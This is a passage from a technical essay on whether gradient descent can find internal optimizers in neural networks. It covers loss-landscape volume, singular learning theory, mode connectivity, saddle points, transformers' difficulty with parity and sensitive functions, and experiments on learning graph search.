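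The amount of training data also changes which solutions are large. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different fractions of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. A network trained on all of the digits also fits any 1% of them, and it does much better on new digits than a network trained on only that 1%. But its basin in the loss landscape of the small training set is much smaller, and training on the small set never finds it. Adding data shrinks nearly every solution, but the poor ones shrink faster, so the good one becomes large relative to them.

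The same could happen to an internal optimizer. On a narrow training set, rules that cover only the few situations it contains may occupy far more of parameter space than a general search procedure. A more varied set would penalise those rules, much as additional tasks did in the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues. If an optimizer's relative volume is small in one experiment, that is therefore poor evidence about training on more varied data.

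Training did not always find the solutions with the largest volume in these experiments. In a toy problem with spiral-shaped classes and in modular arithmetic, the solutions that training found on a small dataset had less volume than those from larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small solutions of the same kind might together fill more space than one large solution. If so, the volume of a single optimizer is a poor guide to how often training finds any optimizer, because there may be a huge number of ways to arrange one.

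### Poisoned networks and the strong version

The volume hypothesis also predicts that bad solutions which training could find, but normally doesn't, are small. To test this, Scherlis and Belrose used an image network with 3.4 million weights. They trained one copy normally and "poisoned" another by adding a term to its loss that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. Both copies did well on the ordinary training data. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, as predicted. Earlier, its volume had been larger because the poisoning slowed its learning. It fell below the normal network's volume only after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit. Fan and colleagues instead poisoned networks by adding wrongly labelled examples. Even when the number of added examples was only about 3% of the number in the original data, the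 resulting solutions were usually noticeably smaller.

The comparison shows that the poisoned solution, which training doesn't normally find, has a smaller basin than a solution that training does find. It doesn't show that training misses the poisoned solution because its basin is smaller. Changing the loss was enough to make gradient descent find the poisoned solution, so the comparison doesn't show that it was unreachable either.

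Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training draws a network from the Bayesian posterior, so that only its loss and its share of the volume matter. A variant of SGD with carefully chosen noise would do this in principle, but it would have to run for an unrealistically long time. Within a valley, ordinary SGD settles along the steep directions exponentially faster than along the shallow ones, so its results don't spread out as the Bayesian formula requires. The random noise in its steps doesn't correct this, because it tends to be stronger in steep directions too. Scherlis and Belrose find it more plausible that volume decides which valley training ends up in, even though it doesn't decide where in that valley training stops.

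They also set out exactly what else could decide the outcome. Let A and B be two regions of weight space with low training loss. Then

P(A)/P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B)

where P is the probability that training ends in a region. The density is how many training runs end in the region relative to its volume. Suppose that A has 1,000 times less volume than B, but training packs its results into A 10,000 times more densely. Training will then end in A ten times as often. A solution with a large basin and a tiny local volume has a high density.

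Scherlis and Belrose count the volume hypothesis as true in a useful sense if the ratio of volumes still matters more than the ratio of densities at the end of training. The doubt about optimizers depends on this holding for optimizers and heuristic models in particular, which the experiments on image classifiers did not measure. One way to find out would be to measure the set of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour, which Scherlis and Belrose propose as future work. This would come close to measuring a basin directly.

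### How a small gain in loss can outweigh volume

The comparisons so far are between solutions with about the same training loss. If an internal optimizer has a lower loss than the other solutions, that can make up for a smaller volume. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, developed for Bayesian models, quantifies this tradeoff.

Let V(c) be the volume of the weight settings around a solution whose loss is at most c above the solution's own. As c gets smaller, V(c) shrinks roughly in proportion to c^λ, which researchers write as

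V(c) ~ c^λ

The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. With one weight w and a loss of w², the loss is below c when w is between −√c and √c, so V(c) is 2√c and λ is 1/2. Each additional weight that the loss constrains in the same way adds 1/2 to λ, while a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. Solutions that leave more weights free therefore have a smaller λ and keep more of their volume as c shrinks.

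Now suppose that there are n training examples and that a solution has an average loss of L nats per example. A Bayesian sampler picks weights in proportion to the starting distribution multiplied by e^(−nL). A nearby setting whose loss is higher by c has its probability reduced by a factor of e^(−nc), so only settings with c up to about 1/n contribute much. Their volume is roughly (1/n)^λ. Multiplying this by e^(−nL) and taking the negative logarithm gives

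nL + λ ln n

apart from smaller terms. The sampler favours the solution for which this sum is lower.

If two solutions have λ values that differ by 10 and there are a million training examples, the solution with the larger λ has a disadvantage of 138 nats, because the natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8. Its volume is smaller by a factor of 10^60. But the loss is multiplied by the number of examples, so a loss about 0.00014 nats lower per example is enough to cancel this disadvantage. With only 1,000 examples, the volume is smaller by a factor of 10^30, and the loss must be 0.069 nats lower per example, which is 500 times as much.

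The effect of loss grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the effect of volume grows only with its logarithm. An intricate optimizer might have a λ 100,000 higher than a competing model's. To offset that with a million examples, its loss would need to be lower by 1.4 nats per example, which is a lot. With a billion examples, it would need to be lower by only 0.002 nats.

If heuristics match the optimizer's loss, the formula favors the solution with the smaller λ, however much data there is. Wurgaft and colleagues used a similar trade-off to explain when transformers memorize their training tasks and when they learn a general method. But like the strong volume hypothesis, the formula describes an ideal Bayesian sampler, and the break-even points could be quite different with real SGD.

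### Short programs and fragile ones

Volume could favour or disfavour internal optimizers, depending on how a network implements search. If the search procedure is a short program that needs only a small part of the network, it should have a relatively large volume. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a learner that picks at random from all the weight settings that fit the data.

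If a small network of width w and depth d can produce the right answers, a larger network of width W and depth D can contain it in a vast number of ways. For example, a spare neuron can have almost any incoming weights as long as its outgoing weights are close to zero. Once there is enough data, networks that fit it but generalise badly fill much less of the weight space. The error of the random learner is at most roughly w × d × W × D divided by the number of examples, leaving out logarithms and some constants. The error therefore depends more on the size of the smallest network that works than on how much the large network could have stored.

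However, a short program doesn't necessarily make a small network. A search procedure is short to write down mainly because it repeats one step many times. In a standard transformer each layer has its own weights, so a search that repeats a step ten times in one forward pass may need the same machinery in ten places, and training has to set each copy separately. A lookup over a few useful patterns could need fewer well-set weights. Mingard's evidence that networks favour simple functions doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't measure simplicity by program length, as *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* notes.

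The more sensitive a network is to small changes in its weights, the less volume it fills. Madhow and Wang's proof requires the small network to keep working after small changes to its weights, such as rounding, because an exact copy of it would fill no volume. In a typical deep network, the effect of a small change can grow exponentially with depth, though some deep networks are more stable. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the sensitivity, even exponential growth worsens it only in proportion to depth.

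If an optimizer has 1,000 crucial weights, and each has to be right to one part in a million instead of one part in a thousand, the volume of its basin is smaller by a factor of 10^3,000, a difference of about 6,900 nats in log volume. If training were a Bayesian sampler, a loss advantage of 0.007 nats per example would make up for this over a million training examples. Fragility would decide the outcome only with far more crucial weights, a much smaller dataset or almost no advantage in loss.

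Actual training can also fail to find short programs for reasons that volume doesn't capture well. For example, one line of code can compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, yet transformers often fail to learn it.

### Basins and algorithms

Referring to an optimizer's basin assumes that each algorithm has its own basin and that training enters one or another. *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms*, a forum post, argues against this assumption using research on grokking. In grokking, a small network learns a task such as addition modulo a fixed number, where the count returns to zero when it reaches that number. The network soon memorises the training examples but fails on new ones. Long after the training error has become very small, it starts to get the new ones right.

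Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the computations inside a network that first memorised its training examples and later used a general algorithm. They found that the circuits for the general algorithm began to form almost at the start of training and kept improving while memorised answers still determined the output. The gradient pointed mainly towards better memorising and slightly towards the general algorithm, so training built both at once. The network did not have to stumble on a path out of a memorising basin. If search can develop in the same way, a network could be growing an internal optimizer while its behaviour still comes almost entirely from heuristics, and no random start would have to fall in a special region for optimizers.

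The post leaves open whether the finding applies more widely. The grokking network has many more weights than its task needs, whereas large language models have few weights relative to their data.

One commenter also objected that two weight settings share a basin only if the network runs exactly the same algorithm in both, including its intermediate steps. By this definition, each new piece of circuitry moves the network into a different basin, and it passes through dozens of them before grokking is complete. This preserves the link between basins and algorithms, but it also makes the size of the last basin a poor guide to whether training reaches it, since the network didn't start there.

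The same commenter thought that the network ends in the largest basin in the landscape. Fan and colleagues found evidence against this in modular arithmetic, where the network moved steadily from a flat solution to a sharp one during grokking. The two claims may not conflict directly, because the commenter thought of size as the number of directions in which the weights can move freely, while Fan and colleagues measured it as the volume of weight space below a fixed loss.

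Another commenter suggested that the general algorithm takes longer because many of its details need to be right at the same time, even though it is simpler overall than a lookup table, which training can build piece by piece because every entry helps. That description fits a short, fragile program, and gradient descent found one anyway in these experiments. However, half-finished circuits for modular addition evidently reduced the loss enough for the gradient to keep improving them, which may not be true of a half-finished search procedure.

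## Whether barriers of worse models block the way

If a half-finished search procedure makes a network's answers worse, a barrier may cut the finished optimizer off from ordinary training.

Researchers once had a similar fear about neural networks in general. According to *Model Merging* (2026), they long believed that the loss landscapes of deep networks contained many poor local minima, which would make training difficult.

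### Why a flat point is rarely a valley

Gradient descent stops only where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. With one weight, such a point is nearly always the bottom of a valley or the top of a hill. With two weights, it can also be a saddle point, where the loss rises in one direction and falls in another, as the ground does at a mountain pass, so training can still reduce the loss from there.

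Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that in large networks nearly all flat points with a high loss are saddle points. At a flat point, the loss can curve up or down along as many independent directions as the network has weights. The point is a local minimum only if the loss curves up along all of them. If a fair coin toss decided each direction, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024 with 10 weights and about 1 in 10^301 with 1,000.

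This calculation assumes that the tosses are independent. If the directions instead fell into ten groups, and all the directions in a group curved the same way, the chance would be 1 in 1,024 even with a billion weights. The weights of a real network work together on the same data, so the tosses may not be independent. The more careful version of the argument comes from physicists' work on random functions, in which flat points with a lower loss have more directions that curve up. Local minima in these functions therefore occur mostly near the lowest possible loss.

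To test whether networks behave like these random functions, Dauphin and colleagues trained small networks on images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. They located flat points with Newton's method, which can converge to flat points of every kind. The points with higher loss had more downward directions, as the theory predicts. They also trained a larger network to compress and reconstruct images of digits until SGD stalled at an error of 1.0. A method designed to leave saddle points quickly then reduced the error to 0.57. A run can therefore stall where the loss is nearly flat around a saddle point, rather than in a local minimum.

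The measurements of flat points are less reliable than they seemed. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, showed that methods of this kind often stop at points that aren't flat. One of their examples is the one-variable function x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x + 40. Its only flat point is at x = −3, but at x ≈ 1.41 the slope falls to about 3.3 and then rises again, so a method that looks for ever smaller slopes can get stuck there. In a deep network, the points where the method stopped had much the same relation between loss and downward directions that Dauphin's team had reported.

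The earlier experiments may therefore have measured the wrong points. This weakens the evidence that bad local minima are rare, but it doesn't show that training gets stuck in them, since gradient descent would keep moving from a point with a slope of 3.3.

Ordinary training gives more direct evidence. Liao and Poggio (2017), in *Theory of Deep Learning II*, trained a network with 188,810 weights on 50,000 small photographs. In some runs they computed the exact gradient over all the photographs at every step, which removes the noise that might move a model out of a shallow minimum. They still encountered no local minima.

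### Paths between trained networks

Even if training rarely gets stuck, separate runs might end in separate valleys. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018), Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues tested this with pairs of networks trained from different random starts. They first moved every weight in a straight line from its value in one network to its value in the other. With VGG-16, an image classifier, both trained networks misclassified about 7% of the test images, but the worst network on the line misclassified 90%, no better than guessing among the ten classes.

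They then looked for a path with one bend. Starting with the bend halfway along the line, they repeatedly picked a random point on the path, computed the gradient of the loss there, and moved the bend to lower that loss. On the finished path, the error never rose above 7.3%.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found such paths with a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two trained ones and used gradient descent to lower the loss of each, moving it only at right angles to the chain. Where the loss still rose between two neighboring networks, they added more. They used ten trained networks for each architecture.

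| Network | Images | Training loss of the trained networks | Highest training loss on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 0.045 |
| ResNet-164 | CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 0.109 |
| DenseNet-40-12 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 |
| Small one-layer network | CIFAR-100 | 1.62 | 1.90 |

The VGG-16 and ResNet-164 figures come from Garipov and colleagues and include a small penalty on large weights. The others come from Draxler and colleagues. CIFAR-100 is harder than CIFAR-10, with 100 classes of photographs instead of ten.

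An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, so most of these barriers are low by comparison. The highest point on the ResNet-56 path has seven times the loss of the trained networks. But the training loss stayed above that level for about the first half of the run, so a barrier this high could block a network only later in training. The true barriers may also be lower, because the method doesn't always find the best path.

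Later experiments connected less similar networks. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) describes paths between networks trained with different optimizers and batch sizes, and a path to a network trained from a deliberately poor starting point. The networks along a path make different predictions on new examples, so they are not all the same function with rearranged weights. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) concludes that the solutions found in practice are all connected.

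Draxler and colleagues use a tiny network to explain why barriers disappear. Two hidden neurons, A and B, are enough to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Swapping the roles of A and B leaves the network's output the same, but on every gradual route from the old weights to the new ones, the network gets at least one case wrong.

With a third neuron, C, neurons A and B can swap roles while the network keeps giving the right answer. C first becomes a copy of B while the output doesn't depend on it. The output then switches from B to C, which leaves B free to become a copy of A. Once B has replaced A, A can take over B's old role from C.

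In *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved a general result based on the same idea. If two networks would each do nearly as well with half the neurons in every layer removed, a path with low loss joins them. The spare half provides room to build the second network while the first still produces the output. A model that is itself an optimizer would not meet this condition if it needed almost every neuron.

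The construction also shows why a path may be of little use to gradient descent. While a neuron has no effect on the output, changing its incoming weights doesn't change the loss, so the gradient for those weights is zero and doesn't move B toward becoming a copy of A. Researchers can build the path because they know both ends of it, whereas gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point.

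### Bad minima that do exist

Mathematicians have also proved that bad local minima exist, where the loss is higher than the lowest possible. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite a proof that most neural networks have them, and a second result that found true valleys of this kind in simple two-layer networks. Theorems that rule out such valleys usually need extreme conditions. One requires more neurons than training examples, which would mean more than 15 billion neurons for the chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues.

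Training may not end in a bad minimum even when one is proved to exist, so some recent theorems describe the training process itself. For certain simplified shallow networks, mathematicians have proved that training from one random start gets past all the bad local minima with high probability and ends with nearly the lowest possible loss. The proofs assume infinitely small steps, and the guarantee improves as the network gets wider and trains for longer. In simulations of shallow and deep networks, SGD and Adam also got past the bad minima, but they typically stopped at a good flat point that wasn't the global minimum.

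These theorems don't help much in determining whether gradient descent can find internal optimizers. If a heuristic model had almost as low a loss as the optimizer, a run that ended in the heuristic model would count as a success by their standard.

Gamst and Walker (2017), in *The energy landscape of a simple neural network*, constructed a task on which training fails. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that its output was a gentle curve plus a rapid sawtooth wave. The network had five layers of five neurons and 136 weights. They then trained 320,000 networks of the same size to reproduce this output, each for 50,000 steps. Training never found a perfect solution, although the hand-set weights were one. On average, the trained networks followed the gentle curve and left out the sawtooth.

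Gamst and Walker also traced paths between the trained networks and the perfect solution. On the way from a trained network, the loss stays almost level, with small bumps, until it drops sharply close to the perfect solution. Along the level stretch, the weights change while the output hardly does, and the teeth of the sawtooth appear only at the end. A likely reason is that a regular sawtooth with half as many teeth fits the target no better than no sawtooth at all.

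Gamst and Walker chose this function to be hard to learn, so we can't infer from it how often real tasks cause the same trouble. Network size also mattered, since the first larger network they trained on the function came quite close to a perfect fit. They expect extra neurons to turn many local minima into saddle points.

### Whether part of an optimizer is any use

Hubinger and colleagues suspected that a large part of an optimizer's algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance. The sawtooth network is a close analogue of this. Whether search has the same problem depends on how much its parts improve performance on their own.

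Suppose that a skill needs k parts, and that each part has a strength between 0, when it is absent, and 1, when it is complete. If the parts are useful only together, the benefit could be the product of their strengths:

a₁ × a₂ × … × aₖ

The slope for each part is then the product of all the other strengths. If every part starts at 0.1, the slope is 0.1 for a skill with two parts and one billionth for a skill with ten. The loss never rises along the way, so there is no barrier, but the slope can be so small that training could take far too long. If strengthening each part also raises the loss slightly, perhaps because the part takes over weights that useful rules depend on, this increase outweighs the reduction from the slope, and the skill has a real barrier around it.

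Now suppose that each part helps as soon as the earlier ones are in place:

a₁ + a₁a₂ + a₁a₂a₃ + …

The slope for the first part is at least 1 from the beginning. Completing each part creates the slope, again at least 1, that training needs for the next part.

The same thing happens when a network has to discover which inputs matter. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each randomly +1 or −1, and the right answer is x₁x₂x₃, the product of three of them (a form of parity). No single input or pair of inputs correlates with the answer, so a learner's predictions don't improve until it finds all three, and there are 161,700 possible triples.

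If the answer is instead x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the first input correlates with it and so stands out among the 100. Once the network uses x₁, it has to find x₂ among the 99 remaining inputs, and then x₃ among 98. That makes 297 candidates in total instead of 161,700. Gradient descent depends on the same correlations, though it doesn't test candidates one by one. Emmanuel Abbe and his co-authors call functions with this structure staircases.

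Older theory also describes learning in stages. Dauphin and colleagues discuss work on student networks that learn to imitate a fixed teacher network. At first, the student's hidden neurons all compute nearly the same thing and the error stays on a plateau. The plateau surrounds a saddle point, and the error falls again once the neurons start to specialise. Someone watching only the error might think training was permanently stuck.

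Gradient descent could also reach look-ahead search through a series of small improvements, if the task rewards short searches. Suppose a game has some positions that need a one-step plan and others that need a three-step plan. In both, the network's rules choose a good move half of the time. The network can also predict the result of a step correctly 70% of the time, and a plan works only if every prediction in it is right.

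A one-step plan then works 70% of the time, which is better than the rules, but a three-step plan works only 34% of the time, which is worse. Better predictions improve performance in the one-step positions, so training can improve the predictions there first. When the predictions are right more than about 79% of the time, three-step plans also beat the rules, and at 90% they work 73% of the time. Training can therefore reach the longer search without ever making the network worse.

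If the game had only three-step positions, relying on the weak predictor would lower the score, and training would favour the rules. A barrier of worse models would then separate the rules from the deeper search, unless something else improved the predictions. Training the model to predict what happens next could improve them, even if the model doesn't yet use its predictions to plan.

A short search can also fail to improve a model overall when its basic machinery takes resources from useful rules, as in the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues. A network with spare capacity is less likely to have this problem, because it can build the machinery alongside its rules and let it affect the output only where it helps. Similarly, networks that learned modular addition built a general algorithm while still relying on memorised answers. However, the unfinished machinery has to affect the output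 at least slightly, or it receives no gradient.

Many real tasks probably contain both short and long problems. In chess, some mistakes lose a piece on the next move, while others matter only many moves later. This makes a complete barrier around search less plausible in chess than in a task like opening a combination lock, where a partly correct combination earns nothing. But a gradual path to longer search requires every step along the way to be rewarded, and a task could reward one-step look-ahead without rewarding anything between that and a much longer search.

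### What connected solutions can show about missing ones

The experiments on connected solutions used only networks that training had found. If training always missed optimizers, none of those networks would be an optimizer, so the experiments can't show whether barriers keep training from reaching them.

Kuditipudi and colleagues proved that such isolated solutions are possible. For a two-layer network of any width, there is a set of training data for which two perfect solutions have no path of equally good solutions between them. Two hidden neurons are enough to fit that data, so a lack of spare capacity doesn't explain the isolation. They also caution that even a fully connected landscape wouldn't guarantee that local search finds the best solution efficiently.

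Even if a barrier separates a heuristic model from an optimizer, gradient descent might still find the optimizer, because another run might start on the optimizer's side of the barrier or reach that side from a model worse than those in the barrier.

Researchers could learn more by starting with a network known to search, either built by hand or trained on different data. They would then look for a path from an ordinary model to that network and measure the slope along it as well as the height. The sawtooth network shows why the slope matters. The path to its perfect solution had only small bumps, so it would come close to passing the usual test for connected solutions, yet 320,000 training runs failed to find that solution.

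## Functions that transformers can express but training misses

The best evidence for doubting that gradient descent can find models that are optimizers comes from functions that a transformer can compute with the right weights but that training rarely finds. The standard example is PARITY, which checks whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed by hand a transformer that computes PARITY for strings of any length, but they could not find such a solution by training. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces the problem to the loss landscape around these solutions.

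### How much a single bit matters

The sensitivity of a function on a string is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. The average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of the same length.

On the string 0110, PARITY has sensitivity 4 because flipping any bit changes its output. MAJORITY checks whether more than half of the bits are 1s, and only two of the four are, so it outputs no. Flipping either 0 would change the output to yes, but flipping either 1 wouldn't, so its sensitivity is 2. FIRST outputs the first bit, so its sensitivity is 1.

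Across all 16 strings of four bits, the sensitivities are:

| Function | No ones (1 string) | One (4 strings) | Two (6 strings) | Three (4 strings) | Four (1 string) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MAJORITY | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| FIRST | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gap widens as the strings get longer. At 100 bits, the average is 100 for PARITY, about 8 for MAJORITY and still 1 for FIRST.

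### Why sensitive transformers are fragile

A transformer's attention layers combine information from different positions by taking weighted averages. In an average over n positions, one bit typically has a weight of about 1/n, so flipping it barely changes the result. This isn't a problem for FIRST (whether the first bit is 1), because attention can put nearly all its weight on that bit. But PARITY (whether the number of 1s is odd) depends on every bit, so the network has to turn a difference of about 1/n into the opposite answer.

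Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, can supply the amplification. It takes the list of numbers that the network holds at one position, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.001, the division makes every difference 1,000 times larger. Hahn and Rofin proved that

C × (average of B²) ≥ s/√(n log n) − H/n

where B is the total amplification across the layers, s is the average sensitivity, H is the number of attention heads and C is a number that grows with the size of the weights. For PARITY, the main term on the right is about 4.7 at 100 bits and 33 at 10,000 bits. Longer strings therefore require larger weights, more amplification or both. For MAJORITY, the same term falls from about 0.37 to 0.26.

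Strong amplification is fragile because it requires the numbers in the list to be almost equal. If a small change to the weights shifts these numbers by about 0.01 in random directions, their standard deviation rises from 0.001 to roughly 0.01. The amplification then drops from 1,000 to about 100, and flipping a single bit may no longer reverse the answer.

Hahn and Rofin's main theorem makes this precise with a lower bound on sharpness, which they define as the average squared change in the output when all the weights move a distance ρ in a random direction. For a function with outputs of +1 and −1, the sharpness on very long strings is at least about s/n, however small ρ is. The theorem assumes that the network's width is more than 12 times its number of layers, which is true of typical language models, and the bound includes a correction that shrinks exponentially with width.

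For PARITY, s/n is 1, which is also the squared error of a network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers. A tiny random change to the weights can therefore do as much damage, on average, as making the network ignore its input. For MAJORITY and FIRST, s/n approaches zero as the strings get longer, so the theorem predicts no such fragility.

The theorem first fixes the size of the change and then lets the strings grow without limit. At any one length, a small enough change could still be harmless, and the theorem doesn't determine how small it has to be. Hahn and Rofin also note that their result concerns the loss landscape, not training, and covers only transformers in which every position can attend to every other.

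### What training does with PARITY

Hahn and Rofin's experiments show that gradient descent can reach a fragile, isolated solution. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. Among the runs that succeeded, sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY. For the other functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. At 25 bits, 39 runs learned PARITY, and their sharpness increased rapidly just as the loss fell to zero. Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that failed, so these results don't show how often training succeeds.

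Training does seem to avoid sharp solutions when more than one solution fits the data. Hahn and Rofin created random functions on 10-bit strings and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings. On the remaining strings, the transformers' answers formed a less sensitive function than the true one. New transformers trained to match this less sensitive function on every string also reached flatter solutions than transformers trained on the true function.

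The difficulty also depends on the architecture. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a running state, learn PARITY easily and apply it correctly to longer strings. They are also trained by gradient descent, so gradient descent can find PARITY in some architectures.

A transformer can work similarly if it has a scratchpad for intermediate results. For PARITY, it writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and one more bit, so each step has a sensitivity of 2, however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded for any finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols and moves between a fixed number of states. When they trained a transformer to compute PARITY this way, its sharpness stayed low even at around 300 bits.

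### Functions that random weights almost never compute

Average sensitivity doesn't show how sensitivity varies across strings. FIRST has a low average, but every string has a sensitivity of exactly 1. MAJORITY has a higher average, yet about 84% of 100-bit strings have zero sensitivity, meaning that no single flip changes the answer. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on the number of these zero-sensitivity strings.

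They proved that if someone draws a transformer's weights at random, then with probability 1 it has at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

zero-sensitivity strings at every sufficiently large length N, where D is its width and L is its number of layers. With a width of 121 and 6 layers, the exponent is 5, so there are at least N⁵ of them. PARITY and FIRST have none, so a random transformer almost surely fails to compute either one on long enough strings. The weights that compute them at every length form a set of measure zero, like a line drawn on a plane, which a randomly thrown dart has no chance of hitting. The theorem doesn't rule out MAJORITY, because its number of zero-sensitivity strings grows exponentially.

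Ordinary layer normalisation adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. This result requires setting that constant to zero, which lets the amplification grow without limit. With a common value of 0.00001, each layer normalisation can amplify differences by a factor of at most about 316.

Kövér and colleagues also analysed the case where the constant is positive. This limits amplification, so the effect of any one bit shrinks toward zero as the string grows. Their proof requires the output to differ from the decision threshold by at least a fixed margin. On long enough strings, no transformer can do this for any function whose answer ever changes, including MAJORITY, which transformers learn well. In the setting closest to practice, the theorem therefore limits what transformers can express at unlimited length, but it can't explain why training finds MAJORITY and not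 PARITY.

At any fixed length, there are only finitely many strings. If a transformer answers all of them correctly with some margin, a small enough change to its weights leaves every answer correct. So if any weights compute PARITY on 30-bit strings with some margin, the weights that do so fill a positive volume, although it may be tiny. The set of measure zero contains only weights that work at every length.

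The theorem may imply little about strings of practical length. Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on 10,000 strings of 100 bits. Every model trained on FIRST or MAJORITY learned its function perfectly, while those trained on PARITY failed. The theorem puts FIRST in the same class as PARITY, but FIRST's average sensitivity is close to MAJORITY's, and average sensitivity was the better predictor at 100 bits.

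### Why random weights are a poor stand-in for training

Kövér and colleagues describe functions such as PARITY as "provably unlearnable" on long enough inputs, but the proof is about randomly drawn weights. To link it to training, they point out that a Bayesian learner can never give positive probability to a set of weights that had zero probability at the start. They acknowledge that training isn't exactly Bayesian, but cite work that ties how well a network generalises to the volume of weight space that computes the target function.

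Gradient descent can reliably reach a solution that fills almost none of the weight space, as in the example of the bowl-shaped loss, or even exactly none of it. In the earlier model with two weights, the perfect solutions lie on the line 2w + b = 7, which has zero area in the plane of possible weights, yet gradient descent approaches the line from every starting point.

For PARITY, though, Hahn and Rofin point out that even the slightest deviation from an exact solution will cause failure on long enough strings. A network could be close enough to answer every 30-bit string correctly and still fail at 300 bits. This would explain why transformers that learn PARITY on short strings usually don't generalize to longer ones. It doesn't show that training fails to find a solution at the lengths it trains on.

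### When the gradient carries almost no information

Training can also fail because the gradient of the loss contains almost no information about which function to learn. With squared error, the right answers affect a weight's gradient only through their correlation with the changes in output that adjusting the weight would cause.

Suppose the target is the parity of some unknown subset of n bits. There are 2^n such parities, and any two agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. A single pattern can't correlate strongly with many of them, because its squared correlations with all 2^n parities add up to at most 1 and therefore average at most 1/2^n. With 100 bits, a typical correlation is around 10^−15. An estimate from 10,000 random examples has an error of about 0.01, which is far too large to detect a correlation that small. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and co-authors proved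 in 2017 that gradients contain very little information about the target for families of this kind.

The calculation averages over the parity functions of all subsets of bits. PARITY is only one of these functions, the one that uses every bit, so an architecture may happen to suit it, as recurrent networks do.

Sparse parities, which depend on only a few of the bits, are less extreme. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 bits out of 100, so a typical correlation is around 0.0001, and detecting it takes on the order of 75 million examples. Yet about 30 examples are enough to identify the right 5 bits, because each one rules out about half of the remaining candidates. A program that checked every candidate would need far less data than gradient descent.

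Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on parities of 5 to 50 bits out of 100, again with 10,000 examples, and found much the same pattern as with PARITY. Fragility probably doesn't explain the 5-bit case, because its average sensitivity is only 5, and a weak gradient is a better explanation. Boaz Barak and co-authors reported in 2022 that ordinary networks do learn sparse parities if they train for long enough, and that the required time grows steeply with the number of relevant bits. The loss stays flat for most of the run, even though the weights are slowly changing to single out the right bits.

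Pseudorandom functions are even harder to learn. Anyone who has the secret key can compute such a function quickly, but without the key no fast method can distinguish its outputs from random ones. One unproven conjecture is that the loss landscape around weights that encode such a function is so rugged that gradient descent would get stuck or wander for an exponentially long time. The calculation for parities suggests that the landscape far from the solution could instead be almost flat, which would be just as bad for training. In either case, if the cryptography is sound, learning the function in reasonable time would be impossible even with other learning methods.

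### Learning to search a graph

An internal optimizer doesn't need to compute parity, so tests that require search are more relevant. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find routes through graphs made of points joined by one-way arrows, with no loops. Given a shuffled list of the arrows, a starting point and a goal, the model had to name, in a single forward pass, the next point on a route to the goal.

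A graph's difficulty depends on its lookahead, roughly the number of steps ahead the model has to search to tell the right first move from the wrong ones. In random graphs with up to 41 points, the lookahead is usually 1 or 2 and almost never above 6. Saparov and colleagues therefore also built a "balanced" set in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common. They removed clues that would let a model guess the answer, such as the starting point being the only one with no arrows leading into it.

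The researchers trained six-layer models on 883 million examples. The model trained on ordinary random graphs had low accuracy at a lookahead of 5, even though its training data included some examples that deep. The model trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on every kind of graph they tested. When they left lookaheads above 12 out of the balanced training data, the model could still handle 13 and 14 but nothing deeper. They concluded from the successful model's internal computations that it computes which points can be reached from each point and extends these sets layer by layer.

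Gradient descent can therefore find a search procedure in a small transformer. But when Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on graphs of increasing size, the share of successful runs fell towards zero. They used 14 random starts for each size and 236 million examples per run, and counted a run as successful if it answered at least 99.5% of the training examples correctly. Eight layers should be enough in principle, because the sets of reachable points can double in size at each layer.

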